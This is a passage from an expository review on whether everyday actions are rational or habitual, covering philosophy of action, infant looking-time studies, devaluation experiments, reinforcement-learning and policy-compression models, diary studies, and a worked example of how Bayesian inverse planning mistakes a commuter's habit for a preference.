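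Cherniak's condition is a far more plausible requirement for having a mind, but it doesn't specify which actions count as "some of the appropriate actions", so an observer can't use it to calculate the probability of a left turn. The softmax rests on a much stronger assumption, that better actions are more likely than worse ones at every choice. A person could satisfy Cherniak's condition and still regularly violate this assumption. Even if Cherniak's version of the strong claim is true, it does not justify treating any particular act as rational.

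### Whether a habitual act is done for a reason

In 1963 Davidson argued that the reasons that explain an action also cause it. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) describes the view that philosophers now call Humean, which holds that an action is a bodily movement caused by a suitable desire and belief, and that any other movement merely happens to the person.

On this view, Maya's turn was an action only if she wanted something and believed that turning left might bring it about. But she knows that her colleagues are to the right. If the turn was not an action, it happened to her, like a hiccup, which is hard to accept because she indicated, checked for cyclists and steered round the corner. A Humean could answer that an old belief about the route still guides her driving, while a newer one guides what she says. That keeps the definition but means she has contradictory beliefs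 about where she works.

Pollard (2006), in *Explaining Actions With Habits*, describes explanations that refer to a habit, something that a person regularly does in characteristic circumstances and that repetition has made automatic. His examples are putting the kettle on in the morning, biting one's nails, and missing a turning by carrying straight on. He thinks that people give such explanations rather rarely, mostly when a habit is annoying or causes a mistake. But he argues that habits could explain a vast number of ordinary actions, including good manners, the use of language and even reasoning. His thesis, *Habits in action* (2002), argued that attention to habits would correct distortions in the prevailing theories of action.

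We can explain an act by what the person hoped to gain from it or by her habit of doing it. Both explanations can apply to the kettle, since she wants tea and always puts the kettle on. But as with the seat belt, the reason need not have produced the act. If she fills the kettle on a morning when she knows there is nothing to drink, habit is the better explanation. For the missed turning, there is no reason to cite.

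Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, also denies that all purposive action has the same kind of explanation. He distinguishes actions people do because they are aware of reasons from actions they do without such awareness. If he is right, filling the kettle can have a purpose even if the person didn't think of tea first.

Pollard's category includes musicians and athletes, whose trained movements closely follow what they are trying to do, as well as nail-biters, who may be trying to stop, so one form of explanation may not suit both. But in cases like Maya's, the observer can explain the action by habit instead of by a belief and a desire. That explanation requires different evidence, because the observer needs to know something about her earlier mornings to tell that she turned left out of habit.

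### Infants and efficient action

If people assume rationality by default, they might start doing so before they know much about other people. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested one-year-olds with a simple animation. A small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the rectangle. In one test the small circle still jumped, although nothing was in its way, and in another it went straight across.

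Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. If they had simply expected the circle to repeat itself, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They apparently expected the circle to drop a familiar movement as soon as it became pointless, which someone acting by habit fails to do.

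*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a control in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the jump was unnecessary from the start. Infants who saw this version did not form the same expectation. Nine-month-olds behaved like the one-year-olds in both versions.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain the results by the principle of rational action. By their definition, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the situation can therefore infer the third. For example, one-year-olds who saw an agent jump while a screen hid part of the scene inferred that there was a barrier behind the screen.

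In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue against the simpler explanation that infants expect everything to take the shortest path. They say that a path can be the shortest only in relation to an end point, so even this expectation involves a goal. They add that infants sometimes accept a longer detour, for instance when the direct way would mean squeezing through a narrow gap.

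These experiments don't show that infants think about minds, so they can't support the strong claim. An infant could expect the circle to move efficiently by relating its jump to the obstacle and the end point as she sees them, without attributing any belief or desire to it. Csibra and Gergely think that adults also do this most of the time, and consider someone's beliefs only when these may differ from reality.

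When someone acts on a false belief, the action is not efficient in the real world. On Csibra and Gergely's account, an older child deals with this by imagining the world as the person believes it to be, where the action does make sense. The child can then go on assuming that the person is rational. An adult does the same thing when they see Maya turn left and conclude that she missed the email about the move.

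*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants also treat an agent's effort as a sign of how much it wants something. In the first experiment, a character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium barrier. To reach a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore reached and refused each target equally often. Then, on flat ground with both targets equally far away, the character went to one of them. The other two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. The table shows the infants' average looking time for each choice.

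| Obstacle | Infants | Chose the target it had worked less for | Chose the target it had worked more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In each experiment the infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had worked less for, which suggests that they expected the other choice. Height could not explain this result for the gaps, nor could path length for the ramps, so the researchers argue that infants have a general idea of cost. They also compared several computational models, and only one that traded rewards against costs, like the naive utility calculus, accounted for these results and for earlier ones such as the jumping study. Looking times varied widely between infants, so the averages support a conclusion about ten-month-olds as a group but are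 weak evidence about any individual infant.

All the costs in these experiments were physical. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants also consider the mental effort of planning. This gap is important for understanding habits, because habits mainly save thought. An observer who counts only the distance Maya drives will miss the mental effort she saves by not planning.

### When a movement has no efficient goal

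If observers expect people to act efficiently, it is not obvious what they should conclude about someone who slides left, slides right and jumps in an empty room. *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* (Schachner and Carey, 2013) found that adults often decide the movement itself is the goal.

In the first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and all 26 said Tim meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements without the balls or boxes, and 49% said he just meant to make those movements. Another 32% proposed an external goal, such as trying to see over something. Only two people said he had no intention. Those who thought the movement was the goal usually expected him to continue the pattern.

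In the second experiment, some participants saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None said that the movement was his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself. The third experiment showed Tim holding a star and jumping towards a box with a star on it. When he only approached the box, nobody said that jumping was the goal. When he jumped towards it and then away again, a third of participants did. Repeating the jumps back and forth made no reliable difference, as 40%, 43% and 33% said so after three, four and five sets of jumps. The inefficiency of the movement, rather than repetition alone, therefore led people to conclude that moving was the goal.

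Schachner and Carey explain the pattern with the same Bayesian reasoning as inverse planning. So many movements are possible that any particular one has a tiny prior probability of being the goal. An observer should therefore consider a movement as its own goal only when it looks intentional and no ordinary goal explains it. This fits the results well, but it also means that the observer never has to give up the assumption of rationality. If a movement can be its own goal, Maya might turn left because she likes turning left. The low prior counts against that explanation, but an observer who has ruled out the box and the email, and has never considered habit, may have no better one.

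Participants in the experiments were not offered habit as an explanation. They had to say whether Tim's actions were intentional or accidental, and then what his intention was. A habitual act does not fit easily into either category, and the experiments gave no history for Tim or for the aliens in the mazes.

### The need for some link between wants and actions

Baker and colleagues offer a computational reason for assuming rationality, based on a comparison with vision. Just as many scenes could produce the same image on the eye, many combinations of beliefs and desires could produce the same action. To choose among them, the observer needs strong assumptions about how mental states lead to actions. Without such assumptions, the observer learns nothing from the action, as with the walker and the two cafés when β was zero.

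This argument shows that wants and actions must be linked somehow, but the link need not be rational. Suppose the walker reliably preferred the worse route, with β at −1 instead of 1. A first step north would then lower the probability of Alba's to 19%, whereas the ordinary softmax raised it to 64%. Her actions are informative under either link, but they support opposite conclusions, and behaviour alone cannot show which link is correct. Habit also links actions to wants, but mainly to past ones, so Maya's left turn is good evidence of where she used to work but not of where she wants to be today.

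The case for assuming that people act rationally is practical. Given a goal, a map and action costs, a planner can predict what a stranger will do in a place where the observer has never seen anyone go. A habit model can predict very little without the stranger's history. Assuming rationality is therefore a sensible default for strangers, but less obviously so for colleagues and family, whose routines the observer may know well.

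### Prediction without beliefs and desires

Some philosophers think that people reason about beliefs and desires less often than the debate suggests. Caruana, in *Habits and Explanation*, complains that discussions of folk psychology, the everyday understanding of other people, have concentrated on beliefs and similar states and neglected habits. Kristin Andrews defends pluralism in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), arguing that people also predict one another from past behaviour, personality traits, social roles, stereotypes and norms, and look for someone's reasons mostly when the behaviour surprises them. A colleague who knows that Maya is punctual can expect her at nine without considering what she wants.

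José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar point about shops and restaurants. A customer who recognises someone as a waiter knows what that person will do, and the waiter knows what to expect from a customer, so neither has to work out the other's beliefs. Simple rules can replace such reasoning in less conventional settings too. Someone who cooperates with a neighbour as long as the neighbour cooperated last time only needs to remember what the neighbour did.

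Like Baker and colleagues, Tadeusz Zawidzki starts from the problem that too many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain any action. But in *Mindshaping* (2013) he argues that people can predict each other largely because they have made each other predictable. They imitate and teach each other and punish those who break norms, so members of a group come to behave alike. In his view, attributing beliefs and desires works as well as it does only because this shaping has already happened.

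Work on imitation gives his view some support. In a study that Csibra describes, most 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead later did the same. Only a minority copied her if she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, which gave her a reason to use her head. Schachner and Carey suggest that children copy apparently pointless movements because they take the movements to be part of the goal. If so, the search for goals could help to spread shared customs, and mindshaping and goal inference would be compatible.

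Defenders of inverse planning can accept much of this. Rules based on roles or past behaviour often predict well but, like the one about Harold and his food truck, they fail when something new happens. Roles also usually involve goals, since it is hard to explain what a waiter is without saying that he brings people food. Pluralism challenges the weak claim more seriously, because if people normally predict their acquaintances from roles and past behaviour, they do not assume by default that those acquaintances are rational, however useful that assumption may be for strangers. The pluralists mostly argue from familiar examples, which show that people could predict one another in these ways but not how often they do. When Gershman and colleagues showed people the same journey eight times, most still expected the traveller to take a new shortcut.

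## How habits and routines produce behaviour

Experimenters can test whether repetition holds an animal or a person to an old action, and they began with rats.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever for food. It may press because it expects food and wants some, or the lever may trigger the press because pressing has so often produced food. While the rat is hungry and the lever works, the two explanations predict the same behaviour. In an experiment that Gershman and colleagues describe, Adams distinguished between them by changing the food's value to the rat.

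Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, some moderately and others for much longer. Adams then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the lever was returned, the moderately trained rats didn't press it, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain why the order of events matters. Because the illness came when the lever was absent, no rat had ever pressed it and then felt sick. The lever also delivers nothing during the final test, so a rat can't discover then that pressing leads to food it now dislikes. A rat that stops pressing must have combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Researchers call this goal-directed control. If a rat keeps pressing, it has not used those facts to guide its behaviour,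 and researchers call its pressing a habit.

Maya faced much the same test when her firm moved. She knows the old office is empty, but if this is her first slip, she has never turned left and found nobody there.

Continued pressing is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because an animal may also keep pressing if it plans badly. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them eat freely before the test. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less when they had just eaten their fill of the food that the lever had produced during training. The rats trained for 16 days fit Adams's pattern, but the rats trained for 2 days do not. They had hardly had time to form a habit, and may not have worked out yet which action produced which food.

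### Values stored from experience

The best-known explanation of Adams's result comes from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies how to learn from reward. A planner works out the value of turning left afresh, from a map and the present worth of each destination. It is cheaper to store one number for each action in each state and adjust it after every experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

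The arrow means "becomes". The reward that follows the action is r, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state, s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each experience moves the stored value. If the reward comes at once and nothing follows it, the γ term drops out and Q moves towards the average reward the action has brought. Computer scientists call this method model-free because it uses no model of what leads to what, and they call planning model-based.

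Suppose that reaching her colleagues is worth 10 to Maya, that α is 0.1, and that the whole drive counts as one action. After six years, the stored value of turning left is almost exactly 10. A planner who read the email about the move would put the value at 0. Maya's stored value stays at 10 after she reads it, because that value changes only when she turns left and experiences the result. The first wasted trip lowers it to 9, and the second to 8.1.

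The extensively trained rats were in the same position, since none of them had pressed the lever and suffered for it. But the moderately trained rats had stored values too, so the account needs a further assumption to explain why they stopped pressing. Gershman and colleagues describe the usual assumption that planning controls behaviour at first, while the stored values are poor estimates, and that the stored values gradually take over as they become accurate.

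The account also predicts when people will rely on stored values. Looking up a stored value takes less work than planning, which requires a search through possible consequences. Gershman and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to hold something else in memory chose as if they were using stored values alone. People with more working memory planned more, and planned choices took longer. On this view, Maya is more likely to turn left if she is rehearsing a presentation on the way.

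### Repetition without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that a habit stores no values at all, only a record of what the person has done. Each action in each state has a habit strength, H, which changes whenever the person acts there:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H [c(a) − H(s, a)]

Here c(a) is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for every other action, and α_H is the speed at which habits change. Reward does not appear in the rule and affects habits only indirectly, because people tend to repeat actions that are rewarded.

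If α_H is 0.01, six years of left turns bring the strength of Maya's habit to almost 1. Twenty working days of turning right at the same junction lower it only to 0.82. If she then turns left by mistake, the habit gets slightly stronger, even though she ends up at an empty building. If she were acting on stored values instead, the same mistake would make the next one less likely.

The two accounts also differ on how much the size of past rewards matters. If someone has taken two actions equally often but one was rewarded twice as much, a stored-value model predicts that the better-rewarded action will persist more strongly, while the repetition rule predicts no difference. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the role of repetition with two tasks that varied how often people made a response, either with its value held constant or independently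 of its value. Responses that people had made more often in training were stronger habits at the test. This kind of habit had little relation to the measures of habit that depend on value.

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a tendency to repeat actions regardless of past reward, and reports that this tendency weakened goal-directed control as repetitions accumulated. Psychologists suggested such a bias more than a century ago, but few current models of reward-based choice include it.

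The difference affects what an observer can learn from Maya's left turn. If habits store values, the turn shows that going left used to be worthwhile for her. If habits store only repetitions, it shows only that she used to turn left, perhaps because the other road was closed for years.

### Sequences that run as one unit

Both rules treat each action separately, but much of everyday behaviour comes in routines. Dezfouli and Balleine suggested in 2012 that people and animals join actions into a sequence, choose the sequence as a whole, and then run through it without deciding again at each step. In simplified form, this is worth doing when

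R̄ × τ > L

where R̄ is the average reward per minute, τ is the number of minutes saved by not stopping to decide, and L is the reward the person should expect to lose by not checking. If R̄ is 2 and running the actions together saves a tenth of a minute, the gain is 0.2. If a check would change the next action once in a hundred times, and missing it would cost 10, the loss is 0.1, so the sequence pays. In a changeable environment L is larger, and it is better to decide at every step.

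*Hierarchical Action Control* describes the standard view, in which habit and goal-directed control compete. Practice strengthens the link between situation and response until it outweighs the animal's knowledge of what the action produces. In the sequence account, habit and goal-directed control work together. Maya makes a goal-directed decision, for a good reason, to go to work. The left turn then follows as a step within "drive to work", without being goal-directed itself.

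This account predicts that a person will perform the actions in a sequence in quick succession and finish it even if something changes halfway through. It also predicts that an interruption, such as roadworks, will make her decide again what to do. There is some support from research on rats. *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) reports that researchers recorded neurons in the sensorimotor striatum, a brain region, while rats learned a maze. Once the rats knew the way, the neurons responded mainly at the beginning and end of the run, as if the whole route had become a single action.

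Adams's rats are harder for the sequence account to explain. An overtrained rat might keep pressing the lever because the press has become a middle step in a sequence, between approaching the lever and going to the food tray. But a rat that evaluated the whole sequence would have no reason to start it, so the account must also explain why the rat does.

### Policies that cost less to run

None of these mechanisms explains why it would be sensible to store habits in the first place. Lai and Gershman's theory of policy compression starts from the cost of fitting one's actions to the situation. A person who always does the same thing doesn't need to notice where she is or what day it is. *Policy complexity* measures how much a person's actions depend on the situation. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* defines it as

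I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / P(a)]

The first sum runs over situations and the second over actions. P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. If she acts the same way in every situation, π(a | s) equals P(a), so the logarithm and the complexity are both zero. Base-2 logarithms give the complexity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

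The theory assumes that people can afford only so many bits. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* gives the policy that earns the most reward within such a limit:

π*(a | s) ∝ exp[β Q(s, a) + log P*(a)]

This is the softmax from the café example with an added term, log P*(a), which favours whatever the person does most often across all situations. When β is near zero, values have little effect and she chooses each action about as often as she usually does. As β grows, her choices depend more on the situation.

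Suppose that before the firm moved, Maya turned left to go to work on nine mornings out of ten. On the tenth, a day off, she turned right to go to the swimming pool. A correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong turn is worth 0. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Complexity | Correct on work days | Correct on pool days | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0 bits | 100% | 0% | 90% |
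| Compressed policy, β = 3 | 0.19 bits | 99.7% | 55% | 95% |
| Ordinary softmax, β = 3 | 0.30 bits | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct every day | 0.47 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The compressed policy is right as often as the ordinary softmax but uses about a third less information. It saves information by making almost all its errors on the rare pool days, when Maya heads for the office nearly half the time. If β fell below about 2.2, the best policy would be to turn left every morning.

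Relying on habit can therefore be rational overall and still produce a wrong act. When Maya turns towards the office on a pool day, with her swimming things on the back seat, she makes a mistake given what she wants and knows that morning. Gershman and colleagues call this locally irrational behaviour. Yet no other policy of the same complexity would have served her better across all her mornings.

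The firm's move adds a second kind of error. Suppose Maya now wants only to reach the new office, but the frequencies in the formula still date from before the move, when 94% of her turns were left. With β at 3, she wrongly turns left 45% of the time, and this rate falls only as she makes more right turns. A repeated sequence of actions can save information in the same way, since each step depends less on the situation.

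### Attempts to create habits in people

On all of these accounts, people should fail a devaluation test after enough practice. Tricomi and colleagues reported this result in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for three days were less likely to stop pressing for it. For years this was the only such demonstration in people.

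De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a mild shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins that counted towards a prize | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
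| Snacks, in New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks of trials | 96 blocks of trials |

In the first experiment, a square on one side of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing a foot pedal prevented it. The researchers then disconnected one wrist while the participant watched and said that wrist was safe. Responses to that side's signal fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other side. People with more practice were not significantly more likely to keep responding to the disconnected side's signal.

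The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but its pattern was wrong because the group with the most practice adjusted at least as well as the group with half as much. In the coin experiment, a "stock market crash" made some coins costly to collect, and participants had one second to respond to each signal. Its results were about four times as likely if extra practice made no difference as if it did. The New York snack experiment, a close repeat of Tricomi's, gave nearly the same ratio. The Amsterdam experiment also failed to find the effect.

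These results are strong evidence that a few days of button-pressing does not reliably create a habit this test can detect, but much weaker evidence about a six-year commute. De Wit and colleagues also point out that telling people an outcome is now worthless may prompt them to plan. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of repetition either, and suggests that habits may take weeks or months to form. In the same experiments, though, repetition made responses feel more automatic, and people who reported more automaticity made more habitual slips. The animal evidence is also mixed, since some later experiments with overtrained animals did not reproduce Adams's result.

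A different reply is that people had formed habits but had time to overrule them. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes how Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. One group practised pressing four keys in response to four pictures for 4,000 trials over four days. The other group stopped after about 40 trials, once they had learned the pairs. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to answer very quickly, those with four days of practice pressed the old keys more often than the others. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the old response is still active even when people choose correctly, and that it appears when they have no time to replace it.

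*The evaluation of devaluation* lists results that support the same conclusion. Luque and colleagues found that people took longer to respond correctly after an outcome lost its value, and that more training increased the delay, but only under time pressure. The paper's main argument is that experimenters in the snack experiments may mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a bowl of sweets may still want another, and press the key to get it.

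The effect of time pressure depends on the task. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, giving people more time to prepare made habitual responses rarer when the correct keys had changed, as in Hardwick's experiment, but more common when an outcome had lost its value. This may be partly because the habitual response in a devaluation task is to press and the goal-directed one is to do nothing, so someone with too little time to press anything will look goal-directed. The researchers therefore also compared pressing for worthless outcomes with pressing for valuable ones.

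In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of control at once. Their 60 participants learned a sequence of actions that sometimes matched the goal-directed response and sometimes conflicted with it. As the title indicates, the interaction between the two kinds of control depended on context.

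A junction usually allows a driver far more than 600 milliseconds, so a shortage of time can't fully explain Maya's turn. Inattention would also explain it, since a driver who is thinking about something else may never start to work out the correct response. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of extra practice within a single session of about an hour, in a task that encourages people to voluntarily stop exerting control. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and about 30% from the next, and have not yet checked whether the task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

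*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes an experiment run outside the laboratory, as a game on people's phones. Longer training did make the participants less sensitive to devaluation, as it had Adams's rats. Yet those who engaged with the game most, and so had the most practice and the most reward, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Practice may therefore produce habits more readily in people who have stopped caring much about what they are doing. The result needs repeating, but it would help explain why it is so hard to induce habits in paid volunteers who are concentrating on a laboratory task.

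### Whether model-free learning is habit

Many researchers use "model-free" and "habitual" as if they meant the same thing. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives a good reason for this. In both cases, people learn by acting and respond based on past rewards, without working out whether the action suits their present needs. A stored value also explains why a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it has learned to avoid.

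The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt that model-free learning is habit. People whose choices fitted model-free learning more closely were more likely to be goal-directed in the devaluation test, when they should have been less likely if model-free learning were habit. Model-based learning predicted neither outcome. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, so it justifies further testing but does not settle the question. Work by Nebe and colleagues supports the same doubt, since how often people had repeated a response predicted its persistence, which had little to do with value-based measures.

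The devaluation test can't distinguish habits based on stored values from habits based on stored repetitions, because it ends before anyone experiences the new outcome. A stored value can change quickly if the learning rate α is large, so a model-free learner may abandon an action after one or two bad experiences. A person with a habit in the everyday sense may repeat an action for weeks despite bad experiences. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to let people keep acting and see whether disappointment weakens the habit. Until more studies do this, an observer who wants to allow for habits has at least two plausible models to choose from, and they give different predictions about what a person will do after a slip.

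### How much of daily life is habitual

The best-known estimates come from two diary studies by Wood and colleagues in 2002. Psychology students at Texas A&M University wore watches that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location".

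In the first study, 70 students reported one activity an hour for a day, and 35% of the activities were habits. In the second, 209 students reported for two days and could list everything they were doing at the time, which raised the figure to 43%. The researchers had expected a rise, because people asked for a single activity tend to mention the one that needs their attention. The share varied greatly between activities:

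| Activity | Share of all entries | Share that were habits |
|---|---|---|
| School work | 32% | 32% |
| Entertainment and news | 14% | 54% |
| Talking and writing to people | 10% | 47% |
| Washing and dressing | 4% | 88% |
| Travelling | 4% | 58% |
| Going to sleep and waking | 3% | 81% |
| Cleaning | 1% | 21% |

A later diary study by Quinn and Wood found a similar figure in the wider community, which matters because students' days may be unusual. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) give the figure as 47% in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, again counting activities that people did almost daily and usually in the same place.

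This definition does not mention automatic behaviour, so participants in the 2002 diary studies also recorded what they were thinking about. In the first study, students thought about something else during 60% of their habits but only 29% of their other activities. The difference also appeared within the same activities, so it was not just that habits are easy things to do. When students drove or watched television habitually, their thoughts were elsewhere 64% of the time and on the activity 28% of the time. When they did the same things less regularly, or in varying places, the figures were 46% and 49%. The students also rated their habits as less important to their goals than other activities, and as less informative to others about what kind of person they were.

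Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing and how automatic it was. They distinguished habitual *instigation*, where habit leads someone to start an action, from habitual *execution*, where habit helps them carry it out smoothly. For example, someone can decide after careful thought to cycle to a new café and then ride there without thinking about the pedals, in which case only the execution is habitual. By participants' own reports, habit started 65% of behaviours and helped with the execution of 88%.

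*Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which seems to draw on the same participants, gives the wording of the questions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the decision to act was something "I did automatically" and "I did without thinking". Across 3,755 reports the average was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, but individual answers varied widely. No point on the scale marks where habit begins, so any percentage of habitual behaviours based on it depends on the cutoff researchers choose. More than two-thirds of the variation was between moments in the same person's week, so it makes more sense to ask whether Maya is acting by habit now than whether she is a habitual person. People acted slightly more habitually when they were sleepier than usual, though sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation.

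The figures of 43% and 65% therefore do not show that life became more habitual between 2002 and 2025. The diaries counted frequent actions in a stable place, whereas the later study counted actions that felt automatic when people began them. A daily walk in different parks could feel automatic to begin, but the diaries would not count it because the place changes. They could count an hour of difficult study at the same desk every day, even if starting it never felt automatic. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* defines habit by how regularly people do something when they have the chance. By that definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as always turning off the lights on leaving a room, though the diaries would exclude the mass because it happens once a year.

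None of these studies made an outcome worthless to see whether the behaviour continued, so none measured habit as Adams did. Rebar and colleagues found that 76% of behaviours matched what people said they intended. If habit started 65% of the same behaviours, then at least 41% were both habitual and intended, and at most 24% were habitual and unintended. An observer who assumed that the habitual, intended behaviours were planned would usually infer the right goal, even if no planning had taken place. Inverse planning is most likely to go wrong with the habitual, unintended behaviours. Their true share is uncertain, because people who have just noticed what they are doing may easily believe that they meant to do it.

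## How a rational model misreads a habit

A commuter has driven to work the same way for years, and the trip takes 10 minutes. Last weekend the council opened a shortcut that cuts it to 7. He has heard about the shortcut and would like to arrive sooner, but every morning from Monday to Friday he drives the old way without thinking. An observer who assumes that he plans his route has to explain why he chooses the slower one.

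### Five mornings on the old route

Suppose the observer considers two explanations. Either the commuter wants only to save time, or he also enjoys the view from the old route, which is worth 5 minutes of driving to him. Few people care that much about a view, so the observer gives the second explanation a prior probability of 0.05. Each minute of driving lowers his utility by 1 unit, and β is 1.

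If he wants only to save time, the old route has a value of −10 and the shortcut −7, and the softmax gives the old route a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. If he also enjoys the view, the value of the old route rises to −5, and its probability becomes 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Each morning on the old route therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the view by about 18.57. They start at 0.05 to 0.95, so after five mornings they are

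(0.05 / 0.95) × 18.57⁵ ≈ 116,000 to 1

By Friday the observer is almost certain that the commuter loves the view, though he may be taking the same route only out of habit. An observer who also allowed for mistaken beliefs might decide instead that the commuter hadn't heard about the shortcut. But if the commuter then mentioned the shortcut in conversation, the observer would have to drop that explanation and would be left with only his love of the view.

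The observer's predictions are good in spite of this. With β at 1, someone who enjoys the view takes the old route on 88% of mornings, which is close to what the commuter does. The mistake shows only when someone uses the inferred preference in a new place. A navigation app that had learned this preference would send him along a scenic road in an unfamiliar city even if that road took four minutes longer.

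### Making the observer less certain

An obvious remedy is to assume that people choose their best option less reliably. With β at 0.1, someone who wants only to save time takes the old route 43% of the time, and someone who enjoys the view takes it 55% of the time. Each morning on the old route now multiplies the odds that he enjoys the view by only 1.29, so after five mornings the probability is about 0.16.

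That conclusion is much more sensible, but the model now fits his behavior badly. It predicts that he will take the old route next Monday with a probability of only 0.45, though he never varies. It also treats his past week as very unlikely, since someone who wants only to save time would take the old route five times in a row only 1.4% of the time.

Nor does the remedy last. The table shows the probability that he enjoys the view if he carries on as before.

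| Mornings on the old route | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 6% |
| 2 | 95% | 8% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 16% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Lowering β delays the false conclusion by a few weeks. The observer could prevent it only by setting β to zero, but would then learn nothing from anyone's behaviour.

Estimating β from the commuter's own behaviour doesn't help either. If he wants only to save time, the value of β that best fits a week on the slower route is zero, which gives that route a probability of one half each morning. If he enjoys the view, the best value is very large, which gives it a probability of nearly 1. Each morning on that route then favours the hypothesis that he enjoys the view by almost 2 to 1, and after ten mornings the observer is about 98% sure that he does. Because his habit makes him consistent, he looks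 like a reliable planner with an unusual taste.

### Errors that repeat

The softmax treats mistakes as independent. Someone who wants to save time makes this one on about one morning in 21, so the model puts the chance of making it five mornings in a row at about one in 4 million. The observer therefore judges another explanation more likely, even though its prior is only one in 20.

If the commuter's mistakes really were independent, more evidence would correct the observer's error. After a single slip on Monday, the observer would think it 49% likely that he enjoyed the view. Two mornings on the shortcut would lower that to about 2%, because someone who enjoyed the view would rarely take it. But a commuter acting from habit never takes the shortcut. The habit that made him drive the old way on Monday was still there on Tuesday, so the second drive added very little information. The observer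 still counts it as new evidence of the same strength. An observer who treated the whole week as one observation would stop at 49%.

More data therefore strengthens the wrong conclusion when errors repeat. Engineers have reason to worry about this because, as Ho and Griffiths note, systems that interact with people commonly assume that people are rational apart from some randomness. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mainly show that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they plan. They also point out that repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that assumes this kind of noisy rationality.

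### Preferences behind biased choices

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that infers from the smoking that this person prefers to smoke will predict the next cigarette correctly but be wrong about what the smoker values.

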